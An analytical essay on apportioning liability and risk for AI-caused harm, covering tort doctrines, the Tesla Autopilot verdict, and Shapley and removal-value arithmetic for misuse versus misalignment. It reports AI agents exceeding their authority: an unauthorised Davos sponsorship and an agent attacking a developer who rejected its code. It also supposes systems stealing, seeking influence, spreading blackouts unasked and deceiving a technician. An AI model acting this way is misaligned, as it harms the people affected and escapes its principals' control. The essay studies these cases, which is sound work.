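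Wright (1988), in *Allocating Liability Among Multiple Responsible Causes*, rejects partial responsibility even in joint-necessity cases and defends full liability for each wrongdoer. If two careless defendants both caused a broken leg, the injury cannot be divided between them. Each is fully responsible for all of it, and a figure of 50% only compares one defendant's full responsibility with the other's. *Brief of Amici Curiae of American Law Professors in Support of Respondents* (2002), which Wright and other lawyers were behind, put this argument to the US Supreme Court in a case about injured railroad workers.

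The professors' brief gives the example of a cup of coffee that becomes fatal once it contains three drops of poison. If three people carelessly add one drop each, each is a necessary cause of the death and fully responsible for it. It would be strange if a fourth careless person, by adding an unnecessary drop, reduced everyone's responsibility to a quarter. In the brief's other example, 100 people each fire a fatal bullet, and each would owe 1% if courts divided liability among them. Only the poison example is an objection to Kaiserman's view, because no single drop was enough to kill. Kaiserman would agree with the brief that all 100 shooters are fully responsible.

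| Account | Each party in the bank case | Each party in the grid case |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern | 1 | 1/2 |
| Kaiserman | Partly responsible | Fully responsible |
| Wright | Fully responsible, if at fault | Fully responsible, if at fault |

The main weakness in Kaiserman's account is that it must separate causes from background conditions. Brown's request could not have led to a theft without electricity, an internet connection and the bank's security flaws. If each of these counts as a partial cause, Brown's share shrinks to almost nothing. Kaiserman replies that when we judge responsibility, we treat normal conditions as fixed and count only the abnormal ones. But then Brown's share depends on whether it is normal for a bank to have such flaws, and two careful judges could disagree about that. Percentages that depend on such judgments are a poor basis for deciding how much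 a victim may claim. Wright's view is better for that purpose because it uses percentages only later, when the defendants divide the cost among themselves. The professors' brief would base that division on the defendants' comparative responsibility, which depends largely on how seriously each was at fault.

### Divisible harm, comparative fault and the missing defendant

Before comparing fault, a court checks whether there is only one harm. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* describes two hunters who fire at a movement in the brush and hit a person. If both shots were fatal, the harm is indivisible and each hunter is liable for all of it. If one hunter wounded the victim's arm and the other a leg, the harm is divisible and each pays for the wound he caused. Likewise, if two companies' AI agents delete different files, each company pays for the files its agent deleted. If both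 agents corrupt the same database, the loss is indivisible.

Unequal contributions don't make a harm divisible. If oil from two factories spills into a stream, catches fire and burns down a barn, nobody can tell which boards each factory's oil burned, even if one factory spilled twice as much as the other. The professors' brief explains that under the Third Restatement, whoever claims that the harm is divisible, normally a defendant, has to prove it.

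Responsibility can also be split unevenly. Suppose one company's agent carelessly publishes a hospital's passwords, and another company's agent later uses them to wipe the backups. The second company answers only for the lost backups, but the first may have to answer for both the leak and the lost backups, because the wipe would not have happened without the leak.

For an indivisible harm, most American courts now use comparative fault. The jury gives each party a percentage according to how seriously it was at fault, and a victim who was also careless recovers less. Two rules then compete over who loses out when one party can't pay:

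- Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any liable party, who can then claim contribution (the others' shares) from the others.
- Under several liability, each party pays only its own percentage.

Some lawyers favor a compromise that spreads a missing share among the remaining parties, including any careless victim, in proportion to their fault.

Suppose a loss comes to $10 million, the jury finds the developer 70% at fault and the user 30%, and the user is insolvent. Under joint and several liability, the developer pays the victim $10 million and gets a worthless $3 million claim against the user. Under several liability, the victim receives $7 million. The table also shows what happens if the victim was 20% at fault and the developer 50%.

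| Rule | Victim receives if developer 70%, user 30% | Victim receives if developer 50%, user 30%, victim 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $10 million | $8 million |
| Several liability | $7 million | $5 million |
| Missing share spread by fault | $10 million | $7.1 million |

The usual complaint about joint and several liability is that a defendant who was 1% at fault may have to pay for everything. This is harsh, but when another defendant can't pay, somebody has to bear the loss, and under several liability it is the victim, who may not have been at fault at all. American states differ on which rule they use, and the Third Restatement leaves the choice to them.

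The choice will often matter in AI cases, because the user may be poor or impossible to find. Nobody has identified the operator of MJ Rathbun, for example, while the companies that supply models are easy to find and have money. Several liability would also give a developer a strong reason to blame an absent user. In the $10 million example, each ten percentage points of fault that the developer shifts to the insolvent user reduces both what the developer pays and what the victim recovers by $1 million.

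### Who answers for the AI's part?

The jury's percentages have to cover the whole loss, but an AI system can't be one of the parties. In *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, Huberman (2020) explains how a victim might then get nothing, because it may be impossible to show that a careless act by the designer, manufacturer or user caused what a learning machine did. Three older forms of liability don't require proof that the person who pays was careless.

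*Product liability* makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. Zonda would have to show that the system's design was defective. American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, such as one in which the system asks for approval before it handles anyone's money. This test brings back much of the argument about reasonable care that strict product liability was supposed to avoid. As under the EU directive, a bank that has only lost money may not qualify for compensation.

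*An employer's liability for employees* would treat the system like a member of staff. Even careful employers have to pay for an employee's wrongs, but only if the employee was still doing the job. Courts call a small departure from the task a detour and a complete one a frolic. An employer is probably liable if a delivery driver hits a cyclist on the way to buy a coffee, but probably not if the driver has taken the van to another city for the weekend.

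The system in the bank case was still doing what Brown had asked, though by terrible means, so the theft looks more like a detour. In the version where it hacked the accounts to increase its own influence, it was on a frolic. A human employee on a frolic is personally liable even when the employer is not. If courts applied the same limit on employer liability to AI systems and changed nothing else, victims would have the fewest people to sue when a system had strayed furthest from its task.

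*Strict liability for dangerous activities* applies to work such as blasting rock. Huberman describes it as negligence with the risk defined much more broadly: the activity itself exposes others to more danger than people normally impose on each other, so liability requires no further carelessness. The harm must still be of the kind that makes the activity dangerous. A blasting company is strictly liable for damage to a house from flying rock, but not for injury to a pedestrian who trips over its parked truck.

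Running an AI agent with hacking tools and open internet access might well count as a dangerous activity, but running one that books restaurant tables would not. As agents become common, it will be harder to argue that the general risk of using them is unusual. Brown's request falls between these two cases because the product was popular but turned out to be able to rob a bank.

| Form of liability | Who would pay in the bank case | What Zonda would have to show | Main obstacle |
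|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Developer | A defect in the system that caused the loss | The loss is purely financial |
| Employer's liability | Brown, or a company that deployed the system | The theft was part of the assigned work | Harsh on an ordinary customer; ends at a frolic |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Whoever carried on the activity | Running such a system is unusually dangerous | The system is in common use |

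### Yao's three types of interaction

In June 2026 Yao proposed choosing among such doctrines according to how the person and the AI system were working together when the harm occurred. The framework borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who analyzes shared action in terms of plans that fit together. Yao doesn't claim that AI systems really share plans with people, only that agents imitate this well enough for people to rely on them. There are three types of interaction:

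- In pure tool use, the person controls each step. The user answers for how they use the tool, and the maker answers for defects under ordinary product law.
- In collaborative planning, the person and the AI divide the work. Either the person sets a goal and the AI chooses the means, or the AI gives advice and the person acts on it, as the lawyers did in *Mata*.
- In autonomous drift, the AI pursues an aim that the person never gave it or approved.

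Courts would use the log of the agent's actions to classify the harmful step rather than the whole incident. They would check whether a person had set a goal, whether a chain of subgoals connected that goal to the harmful step, and whether the step was within the agent's permissions. They would also check whether the agent had taken a high-risk action, such as an irreversible or legally binding one, without asking for confirmation.

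Yao compares an agent that chooses harmful means of pursuing the user's goal to an independent contractor. Someone who hires a contractor and leaves the methods to them is generally not liable for those methods. If the agent instead pursues an aim of its own, Yao treats it as being on a "frolic", the legal term for an employee acting outside the job for their own purposes. In that case, Yao argues, the user is not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a design that allowed the agent to depart from the user's goal.

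The Davos sponsorship case is an example of collaborative planning. Sebastian Heyneman wanted access to the forum, and his AI agent tried to get it by agreeing to a sponsorship he had never authorized. The agent should have asked him before making such a large commitment. If it could negotiate and agree to payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step, its developer or deployer may be liable. But if Heyneman had knowingly given it authority to sign contracts, he may share the fault. He paid nearly 4,000 euros, so if a court found him 25% at fault, he could recover at most about 3,000 euros.

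The February 2026 attack on Scott Shambaugh involved more than one type of interaction. The interaction began as collaborative planning, when the operator set the agent to work on scientific software, and moved toward autonomous drift when the agent answered a rejection with a personal attack. The agent then published the post without review, which raises the same design question as the Davos sponsorship. The operator's liability depends on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether there were warning signs. The instruction "you respond, dont ask me" would count heavily against them. A developer or deployer could still bear the main liability if the system let the agent publish damaging claims about people without review.

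Harmful means and a new aim are harder to tell apart than Yao's sorting rule suggests. The agent may have attacked Shambaugh to pressure the project into accepting its code, which would make the attack a means to the operator's goal. Or it may have been retaliating, which was no part of that goal. Under Yao's rule, the operator could share liability in the first case but would owe nothing in the second. The log alone may not be enough to tell which happened, because an agent's stated reasons are weak evidence of why it acted.

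The comparison with contractors also supports only part of Yao's argument. A human contractor who uses harmful methods pays for the harm. An AI system can't pay, so Yao holds liable whoever built or deployed it without adequate limits. That may be good policy, because developers are often best placed to add spending caps and confirmation steps. But contractor law explains only why the user doesn't pay. The developer's liability needs a separate justification, which Yao finds in defective design.

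In the bank case, the theft was a means to Brown's goal, so the developer would probably be liable for letting the system act without confirmation, and Brown would not. In California, AB 316 would stop the developer from arguing in its defense that the system had acted autonomously.

Yao turns these conclusions into a standard for developers. Agents should ask before high-risk actions, show how certain they are, periodically check that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. If the records are missing, a court could assume they would have counted against whoever controlled them. This would help a victim in Zonda's position, but the framework doesn't assign percentages of responsibility, and Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested it against court decisions. Users may also get into the habit of approving every request without reading it.

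### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Florida case shows how a jury divides fault when a driver and an automated system both fail. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

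The victims' lawyer accepted that McGee had been negligent. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, the lawyer argued that Tesla was also at fault because Autopilot did not disengage when drivers showed signs of distraction. Tesla replied that the car was not defective and that McGee alone was to blame. But even if McGee was fully responsible, inferring that he was solely responsible would commit what Kaiserman calls the pie fallacy.

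In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%, Claims Journal (2026) reports. According to CBT News, Tesla owed $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, or 33% of about $129 million in losses. Florida generally uses several liability, so Tesla did not have to cover McGee's share. Under joint and several liability, it could have owed the full amount, less any credit for the settlement.

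Only Tesla has to pay the punitive damages. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) explains that the jury was to consider Tesla's knowledge of the danger, the degree of its misconduct and its financial resources. None of these depends on how much of the crash Tesla caused. As a result, Tesla owes almost twice what the victims lost, even though it was one-third responsible.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a brief in which the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia ask the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. A limit based on Tesla's own share of the compensation would cut the punitive damages from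 $200 million to about $128 million, while a limit based on the victims' entire loss would not reduce them.

Business groups have also backed Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry, and Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief asking the court to reverse the verdict. The appeal was still pending in August 2026. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems died in committee in March, but its sponsor can file it again, according to Electrek.

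## The arithmetic of shared risk: why the parts need not add up to the total

The jury in *Benavides* divided responsibility for a crash that had already happened, whereas forecasters have to divide the probability of a future catastrophe among risk sources such as misuse and misalignment. Some catastrophes would need both sources, though, and in others either one alone would be enough.

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%. Imagine 100 equally likely futures, of which ten end in catastrophe.

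| What brings about the catastrophe | Futures out of 100 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse alone | 2 | An attacker orders a worldwide blackout, and an obedient AI carries it out |
| Misalignment alone | 3 | An AI doing ordinary work shuts down the world's grids for a purpose of its own |
| Both, and both were needed | 4 | An attacker orders a local blackout, and the AI, unasked, spreads it worldwide |
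| Both, and either was enough | 1 | An attacker's AI and an unprompted AI each cause a worldwide blackout at the same moment |

Each future represents one percentage point of risk.

### Removal values

The removal value of a risk source is how much the total risk would fall if someone eliminated that source and everything else stayed the same. Eliminating misuse would prevent the two catastrophes that come from misuse alone and the four that need both sources, but not the one in which either source was enough.

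Removal value of misuse = 2 + 4 = 6

Removal value of misalignment = 3 + 4 = 7

These values add up to 13 points, although the total risk is 10. Four futures count toward both values and one counts toward neither, so the sum is 10 + 4 − 1. The calculation applies the but-for test to ten possible catastrophes, so it misses overdetermined ones. If only one future needed both sources, and either source alone was enough in four, the removal values would be 3 and 4, which add up to 7, less than the total.

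Eliminating both misuse and misalignment reduces risk by less than the sum of their removal values. If misuse is eliminated first, only four catastrophes remain, so eliminating misalignment then reduces risk by 4 points, not 7. If misalignment is eliminated first, that reduces risk by the full 7 points, and eliminating misuse then reduces it by only 3.

The remaining risk is also useful to know. Someone who expects engineers to solve the alignment problem will want to know how much risk misuse would still pose, which is 2 + 1 = 3 points. If misalignment were the only source, the risk would be 3 + 1 = 4 points. These two figures add up to 7 because neither includes the four joint futures and both include the overdetermined one.

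### Rothman's causal pies

Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, have long dealt with this arithmetic. *Educational note*, a short guide to types of causes, explains that Kenneth Rothman introduced a model in 1976 in which causes combine to produce a disease. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) define a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease, and call each condition in the set a component cause. They draw the set as a pie with one slice for each component, and no slice is superfluous. The model is close to the NESS test, but epidemiologists use it to count cases.

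Their example uses invented rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people per year:

| | Does not drink | Drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Does not smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smokes | 4 | 12 |

If the people who do both had never smoked, their rate would be 3 instead of 12, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%. If they had never drunk alcohol, their rate would be 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of every 12, or 67%. Epidemiologists call these percentages attributable fractions. They add up to 142% because some of the cancers needed both smoking and alcohol, and those cases are counted twice. A disease may need many component causes, each with its own fraction, so Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum has "no upper limit". In the AI example, the attributable fractions are 60% for misuse and 70% for misalignment, which add up to 130%.

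The shares of harm attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%, but scientists have often assumed otherwise. In the 1970s a paper from the US National Institutes of Health attributed up to 40% of cancer to exposures at work. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that these left much less than 40%. The estimate may have been too high, but Rothman and Greenland point out that this objection fails, because smoking and asbestos at work can both contribute to the same cancer. Anyone who argues that misalignment can account for at most 40% of AI risk because misuse accounts for 60% is making the same mistake.

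Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, describes a famous table that encouraged people to treat the shares of different causes as if they must add up to 100%. In 1981 Richard Doll and Richard Peto estimated the causes of US cancer deaths for the government, attributing 30% to tobacco, 35% to diet and smaller shares to other causes. The figures came to 97%. Doll and Peto warned readers not to add them up, but many people did. When Peto published nearly the same figures in 1985, the table had a new line giving the total as "200 or more", and a note that the earlier sum was close to 100 only by coincidence.

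The attributable fractions of two causes add up to more than 100% when the cases that needed both causes outnumber those in which either cause alone would have been enough. Krieger holds that the fractions must exceed 100% in total whenever several causes contribute to an outcome, which is too strong, because in the grid case both fractions are zero.

Rothman and Greenland also show that people can overlook a cause when it doesn't vary among the cases they see. In their example, chickens develop yellow legs only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds sees the trait in only one and considers it genetic. Another farmer keeps only that breed, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and attributes the trait to diet. Similarly, a company that offers one AI system to many kinds of customers might attribute its incidents to bad users,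 while a company that gives the same staff several AI systems might attribute identical incidents to bad models.

A cause's measured strength also depends on the prevalence of the causes it interacts with. If developers made misalignment rarer, the removal value of misuse would fall from 6 points toward 3, even if attackers behaved as they do now.

### Counting involvement

A different way to measure a source is to count every catastrophe in which it would be a cause under the NESS test. This adds the overdetermined future to both totals:

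Involvement of misuse = 2 + 4 + 1 = 7

Involvement of misalignment = 3 + 4 + 1 = 8

The sum is 15, because five futures involve both sources and count twice.

Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, complain that textbooks confuse two measures. In their terms, the excess fraction is the share of cases that removing the exposure would prevent, and the etiologic fraction is the share in which the exposure played a part. In one of their examples, radiation from a nuclear test reaches a group of soldiers. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukemia, but only 18 would have done so without the radiation. The excess fraction is therefore 6/24, or 25%.

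The etiologic fraction could be 25% or 100%. If the radiation caused mutations in six soldiers and had no effect on the others, it is 25%. But the radiation might instead have brought all 24 cases forward by five years, including six that would otherwise have occurred after the 20-year period ended, in which case it contributed to every one. The number of cases is the same either way, so studying more soldiers would not show which happened. At 25%, every claim would fail in court, even if the radiation had made all 24 soldiers ill sooner. This is another reason to treat the formula for the probability of causation as giving only a minimum.

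Forecasters have a similar problem. Suppose they somehow know that the risk is 10 points with both sources present, 3 with only misuse, 4 with only misalignment, and 0 with neither. Those four figures fit the original example, but they also fit others:

| Misuse alone | Misalignment alone | Both needed | Either enough | Removal values | Involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 6 and 7 | 6 and 7 |
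| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 and 7 | 7 and 8 |
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 6 and 7 | 9 and 10 |

The removal values are the same in every row, but the involvement of misuse ranges from 6 points to 9. *Unraveling Causality* (2025), a review of methods in epidemiology, notes that, in general, a model of sufficient causes is more detailed than a model of what would happen under each intervention. Estimating involvement therefore requires knowing how catastrophes would come about, and little is known about this for events that have never happened.

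Removal values have their own weakness because they depend on when the forecast ends. Greenland and Robins give the extreme case of rabies among Americans born in 1860. Rabies killed everyone who developed its symptoms, but they would all have died within 120 years of infection anyway, so its excess fraction over that period is zero. Similarly, if eliminating misuse would only delay a catastrophe from 2040 to 2060, it counts as preventing the catastrophe in a forecast that ends in 2050 but as having no effect in one that ends in 2100. When timing matters, Greenland and Robins suggest measuring years of life lost. For a catastrophe, the equivalent would be years of delay.

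### Importance measures in reactor safety

A nuclear reactor has many backup systems, so an accident usually requires several failures together. Engineers use importance measures to rank the plant's parts by how much they affect the risk. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined one such measure, risk reduction worth, which is the reactor version of removal value.

Another, the Fussell-Vesely measure, corresponds to involvement. It relies on minimal cut sets, which are sets of failures just sufficient to cause an accident. A part's score is the probability that, if an accident happens, at least one completed cut set includes that part. Misuse would score 7/10, or 70%, and misalignment 80%. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip (1981), in *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other*, explain that removal and involvement rank reactor safety systems in virtually the same order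 because two cut sets almost never occur at once. AI forecasters can't rely on this, because several sufficient causes could easily occur together if many copies of a model share a flaw or many attackers get the same tool.

Engineers also ask how much worse the risk would be if a part were certain to fail. A part's risk achievement worth is that higher risk divided by the current risk. Take a steel vessel with a one in a million chance of bursting, in a plant with a one in 10,000 chance of an accident. Making the vessel unbreakable would cut the risk by about 1%. But if the vessel did burst, an accident would be certain, so its risk achievement worth is 10,000. A funder looking for improvements can therefore ignore the vessel, but an inspector still needs to consider it. An AI safeguard that almost never fails could also contribute little to the current risk but raise it greatly if it failed.

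In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the US nuclear regulator that the definition of importance was "somewhat arbitrary". Plants also used different cutoffs for a high score, and nobody knew how those choices related to the actual risk. The committee warned that a group of parts may matter even when no single part does, as with the two attacks in the grid case. It preferred to skip importance scores where possible and calculate how each available decision would change the chance of an accident.

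### The Shapley value

None of the measures so far gives shares that add up to 10. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, always does. Each source's share is the average amount by which the risk rises when that source is added, taken over every possible order of adding the sources one at a time, starting from none.

| Order | Rise when misuse arrives | Rise when misalignment arrives |
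|---|---|---|
| Misuse first | 3 | 7 |
| Misalignment first | 6 | 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Each row adds up to 10, so the averages do too. For any number of sources, the formula is:

φ(i) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φ(i) is the share of source i and n is the number of sources. S is any group of sources that leaves out i, s is the number of sources in that group, and v(S) is the risk when only those sources are present. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The second is the extra risk when i joins them. With two sources, each proportion is 1/2:

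φ(misuse) = 1/2 × (3 − 0) + 1/2 × (10 − 4) = 4.5

φ(misalignment) = 1/2 × (4 − 0) + 1/2 × (10 − 3) = 5.5

With only two sources, a shortcut is to give each source the futures it causes alone plus half of every future that involves both. Misuse then gets 2 + 2 + 0.5 = 4.5.

Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip found a more concrete meaning for these shares. Reliability engineers sometimes calculate the probability that a given part's failure will be the one that brings down the system. This probability equals the Shapley value if every order of failure is equally likely and nobody repairs anything. On the same assumptions, 4.5 points is the probability that a catastrophe occurs and the arrival of misuse sets it off.

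The shares depend heavily on the assumptions. If a human always acts first, as Brown did in the bank case, misalignment tips all four joint futures, and the shares become 3 and 7. Repairs also change the shares. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip describe a system of three identical parts that fails when the third part and at least one other are down. Without repairs, the third part's share is 2/3. With repairs, it is about 1/2 if the parts are rarely down and close to 1 if they are nearly always down. AI developers do repair their systems, so giving every order equal weight is only a convention.

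### Which figure suits which decision

| Figure | Misuse | Misalignment | Sum | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal value | 6 | 7 | 13 | Deciding whether to eliminate one source now |
| Involvement | 7 | 8 | 15 | Estimating how often a source would be among the causes |
| Risk with only that source present | 3 | 4 | 7 | Planning for a world in which the other source is gone |
| Shapley value | 4.5 | 5.5 | 10 | Dividing a fixed total, such as a bill |

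Suppose a funder will pay up to $1 billion for each percentage point of risk prevented, and a program that would eliminate misuse costs $5 billion. The program would prevent 6 points, so the funder should pay for it. A funder who relied on the Shapley value would wrongly turn it down, because by that measure the program is worth only $4.5 billion. But if someone else is already certain to eliminate misalignment, the program will prevent only 3 points and the funder should refuse.

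Removal values can mislead two funders who don't talk to each other. Suppose each is willing to pay up to $1 billion to prevent one point of risk. One spends $5.5 billion to eliminate misuse because that alone would prevent 6 points. The other spends $6.5 billion to eliminate misalignment because that alone would prevent 7. Together they spend $12 billion to prevent 10 points, which they value at only $10 billion.

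In practice nobody can eliminate either source, and for small reductions the separate effects nearly add up to the joint effect. Suppose one program stops misuse in 10% of the futures where it would occur, and another independently does the same for misalignment. Separately they would prevent 0.6 and 0.7 points, which add up to 1.3, and together they would prevent 1.27. Funders who can only slightly reduce a source can therefore use removal values and mostly disregard each other's work. If they used 10% of the Shapley values instead, they would expect a combined reduction of only 1 point.

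### Should the shares add up?

The best argument for shares that add up is that some decisions divide a fixed sum. If a government set up a $10 billion compensation fund and charged each source $1 billion per point of removal value, it would collect $13 billion. Greenland and Robins raise the same problem for a worker with lung cancer who smoked and was exposed to asbestos. If each responsible party pays its attributable fraction of the loss, the worker could receive more than the whole loss.

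A second argument comes from Doll and Peto's experience, which showed that people add up the numbers in a table regardless of the accompanying text. A forecaster who publishes 6% and 7% can therefore expect some readers to conclude that the total risk is 13%.

If the shares must add up, the Shapley value is a reasonable choice. It is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
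- Sources that always make the same difference get the same share.
- A source that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- When two separate risks are combined, each source's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

One can instead divide the total along a particular order, as Mason and Tu (2008) propose for diseases in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*. This makes sense if the order is known, for instance because one program will start years before the other.

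The main argument against an additive division is that the facts don't determine it. Five of the ten catastrophes involve both sources, so the share assigned to misuse could be anything from 2 points to 7, depending on how those five are divided. Greenland and Robins consider how to split such cases "a legal rather than a scientific problem". They note that courts have often held the asbestos company responsible for all the cases that also involved smoking. An equal split is just as much a policy choice, even if it looks neutral. Treating the result as a fact about the causes would also be a version of the pie fallacy.

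A planner also can't tell from the additive shares, 4.5 and 5.5, that four of the ten catastrophes would be preventable from either side, so that for those four it would be enough to work on whichever source is cheaper to reduce. A forecaster who wants figures that add up can publish the original four: 2, 3, 4 and 1. They total 10 without splitting any future between the two sources, and every other figure in the example can be calculated from them. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (2023) takes a similar approach to disease by giving percentages to classes of causal pies instead of to single exposures. The drawback is that the list gets long as sources are added. Five risk sources can combine in 31 ways, even before anyone separates the catastrophes that needed every source in a combination from those that didn't.

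### Splitting a category

Shapley shares also depend on how the forecaster lists the sources. Misuse requires a person who wants to do serious harm, access to a capable AI system, and the absence of a safeguard that would stop them. If the forecaster lists these as three sources instead of one, the shares change even though the ten catastrophes are the same.

| How the forecaster lists misuse | Total share of misuse | Share of misalignment |
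|---|---|---|
| One source | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Two necessary parts | 5 | 5 |
| Three necessary parts | 5.25 | 4.75 |

With misuse split into three parts, each of the four joint catastrophes now has four necessary causes, so misalignment's share of those 4 points falls from 2 to 1. Its share of the overdetermined future rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because misuse is now enough only when all three of its parts are present. The 3 points from misalignment alone don't change, so misalignment's total is 4.75. Misuse has overtaken misalignment as the larger source only because someone described it in more detail. The removal value of misalignment is still 7, and the removal value of each part of misuse is 6.

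Not every split has this effect. If the forecaster divides misuse into attacks by governments and attacks by criminals, and no future involves both, each joint catastrophe still involves one kind of misuse and one misaligned system, so misalignment still accounts for 5.5 points.

A forecaster could prevent the shift by first dividing the total between misuse and misalignment, then dividing misuse's share among its parts. But this works only if misuse and misalignment are the right categories to start from. Someone who started with intent, access, safeguards and misalignment as four equal sources would get different shares from the same ten futures.

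## Rules for assigning a catastrophe to misuse, misalignment or another source

The ten catastrophes in the last example came already sorted: two from misuse, three from misalignment and five from both. In practice someone has to do the sorting, either in advance for a forecast or afterwards for an incident report. There are at least five rules for doing it:

- *Last actor:* assign the event to whoever took the last step before the harm.
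- *Intent:* assign it to whoever intended the harm.
- *Main cause:* assign it to the most important cause.
- *Every cause:* assign it to every source that passes a causal test.
- *Countermeasures:* assign it to the source whose countermeasures would have stopped it.

Under all five rules, the theft in the bank case is misuse if Brown orders it and misalignment if Brown asks only for money. The request for money passes the causal tests, but it doesn't count as misuse because Brown had no harmful purpose.

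The rules classify the grid case differently. The table includes a third version, in which the attacker orders a local blackout and the attacker's AI spreads it worldwide without being asked. An AI that only follows orders counts as its user's tool. The every-cause rule uses the NESS test.

| Rule | Bank case: Brown asks for money | Grid case: both attacks at 2:00 | Grid case: second attack at 2:05 | Grid case: the AI spreads a local blackout |
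|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last actor | Misalignment | No answer, because they tie | Misuse | Misalignment |
| Intent | Misalignment | Both | Both, though the second attack did nothing | Misalignment, for the damage beyond the order |
| Main cause | Misalignment | No answer | Misuse | Depends who is judging |
| Every cause | Misalignment | Both | Misuse | Both |
| Countermeasures | Misalignment | Neither | Neither, apart from the five minutes | Both |

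The choice of rule can change a forecast greatly. If the AI acts last in the four catastrophes that need both sources, the last-actor rule assigns two of the ten to misuse and seven to misalignment, and can't be used to classify the tenth. The every-cause rule assigns seven to misuse and eight to misalignment. Two forecasters who agree about all ten could therefore report that misuse accounts for 20% of the risk or for 70%.

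### The last actor

Investigators can often tell from logs who acted last, without working out what anyone wanted. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, a forum post about existential risks, uses a similar idea to separate sources of risk from risk factors. A war is a source if it drives humanity extinct, but a risk factor if it only leaves people less able to deal with other dangers, because something else then strikes "the final blow".

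But the danger may have come from an earlier step. Suppose a misaligned AI convinces a laboratory technician that a dangerous virus is a vaccine, and the technician releases it. The technician meant no harm, so the event isn't misuse, but the last-actor rule doesn't let us call it misalignment either, because the AI didn't act last.

The rule also has to treat obedient AI systems as tools. Otherwise, every attack that a person carried out through an AI agent would be attributed to the AI. But to decide whether an AI was only a tool, we have to know what its user wanted, which brings back the problem the rule was supposed to avoid.

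### Intent and responsibility

The intent rule matches the ordinary meaning of "misuse" and separates people who need deterring from systems that need fixing. *Risk Decomposition*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety organization CeSIA, similarly groups risks by who is responsible. In misuse, the AI is just a tool and the harm comes from human goals. In misalignment, AI systems behave in unintended ways, independently of what humans want. A third category, systemic risk, covers harm for which responsibility is spread over many actors and connected systems. CeSIA acknowledges that some cases fall between categories, such as harm from a misaligned system that interacts badly with the wider economy.

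"Responsible" has an unusual meaning here. For misalignment, it indicates which party's behavior went wrong, not who must answer for it.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from published sources, codes separately whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the cause was intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The theft in the bank case would count as an intentional act by an AI after deployment. This improves on a single label, because who acted and what they intended are different facts. But an event like the grid case has both a human and an AI cause, so someone choosing a single code for the actor would have to leave one out or choose "other".

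In the late version of the grid case, the second AI's attack was as deliberate as the first but had no effect. Intent alone is therefore not enough, and the rule needs a causal test. It also needs a way to handle people whose plans go wrong.

A commenter on a 2023 forum post suggests one rule, using the example of someone who tries to become a dictator with an AI but fails to align it. The commenter classifies this as an accident, because what people wanted from an AI doesn't matter if they are completely unable to get it. The rule works for this case but less well for an attacker who wanted a local blackout and caused a worldwide one, since the attacker achieved the original goal and much more.

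### Krueger's objection

The post that prompted this comment, AI researcher David Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), argues that the two categories leave out negligence. Krueger thinks "accident" makes a catastrophe sound unpredictable when developers should have foreseen it, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted it to happen. He expects most of the danger to come from people who don't want a catastrophe but will accept some risk of one for a large personal benefit. In the bank case, the developer that skipped its security tests fits this description.

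Several readers replied that calling something an accident doesn't excuse anyone. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, and the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. Others agreed with Krueger that "accident" suggests nobody is at fault, and one noted that people who work on road safety are abandoning the word for that reason.

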